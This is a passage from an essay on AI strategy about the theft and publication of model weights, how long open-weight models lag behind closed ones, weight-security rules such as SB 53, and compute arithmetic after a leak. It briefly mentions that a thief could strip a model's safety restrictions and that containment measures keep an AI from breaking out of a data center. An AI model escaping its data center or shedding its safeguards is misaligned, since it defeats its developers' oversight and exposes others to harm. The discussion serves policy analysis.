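Theft makes an even bigger difference. An army that captured a Tiger tank still had to learn how to build more, but whoever steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can run as many copies as their chips allow. Publishing the weights lets anyone do the same. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, and Epoch AI finds that the best models with published weights have lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026. A thief could also remove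 the safety restrictions and use the model's full capabilities against its original developer.

Protecting weights may therefore matter more to a restricted group than making its model slightly better. Alexander notes that some safety rules help with this. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights, and keeping an AI from breaking out of a data center also helps keep spies from breaking in. If the weights leaked anyway, the developer would still have its lead in compute. If restrictions halved its output per unit of compute, then under the linear law it would have 3.5 times the thief's output with seven times the compute, but would only match the thief with twice the compute.
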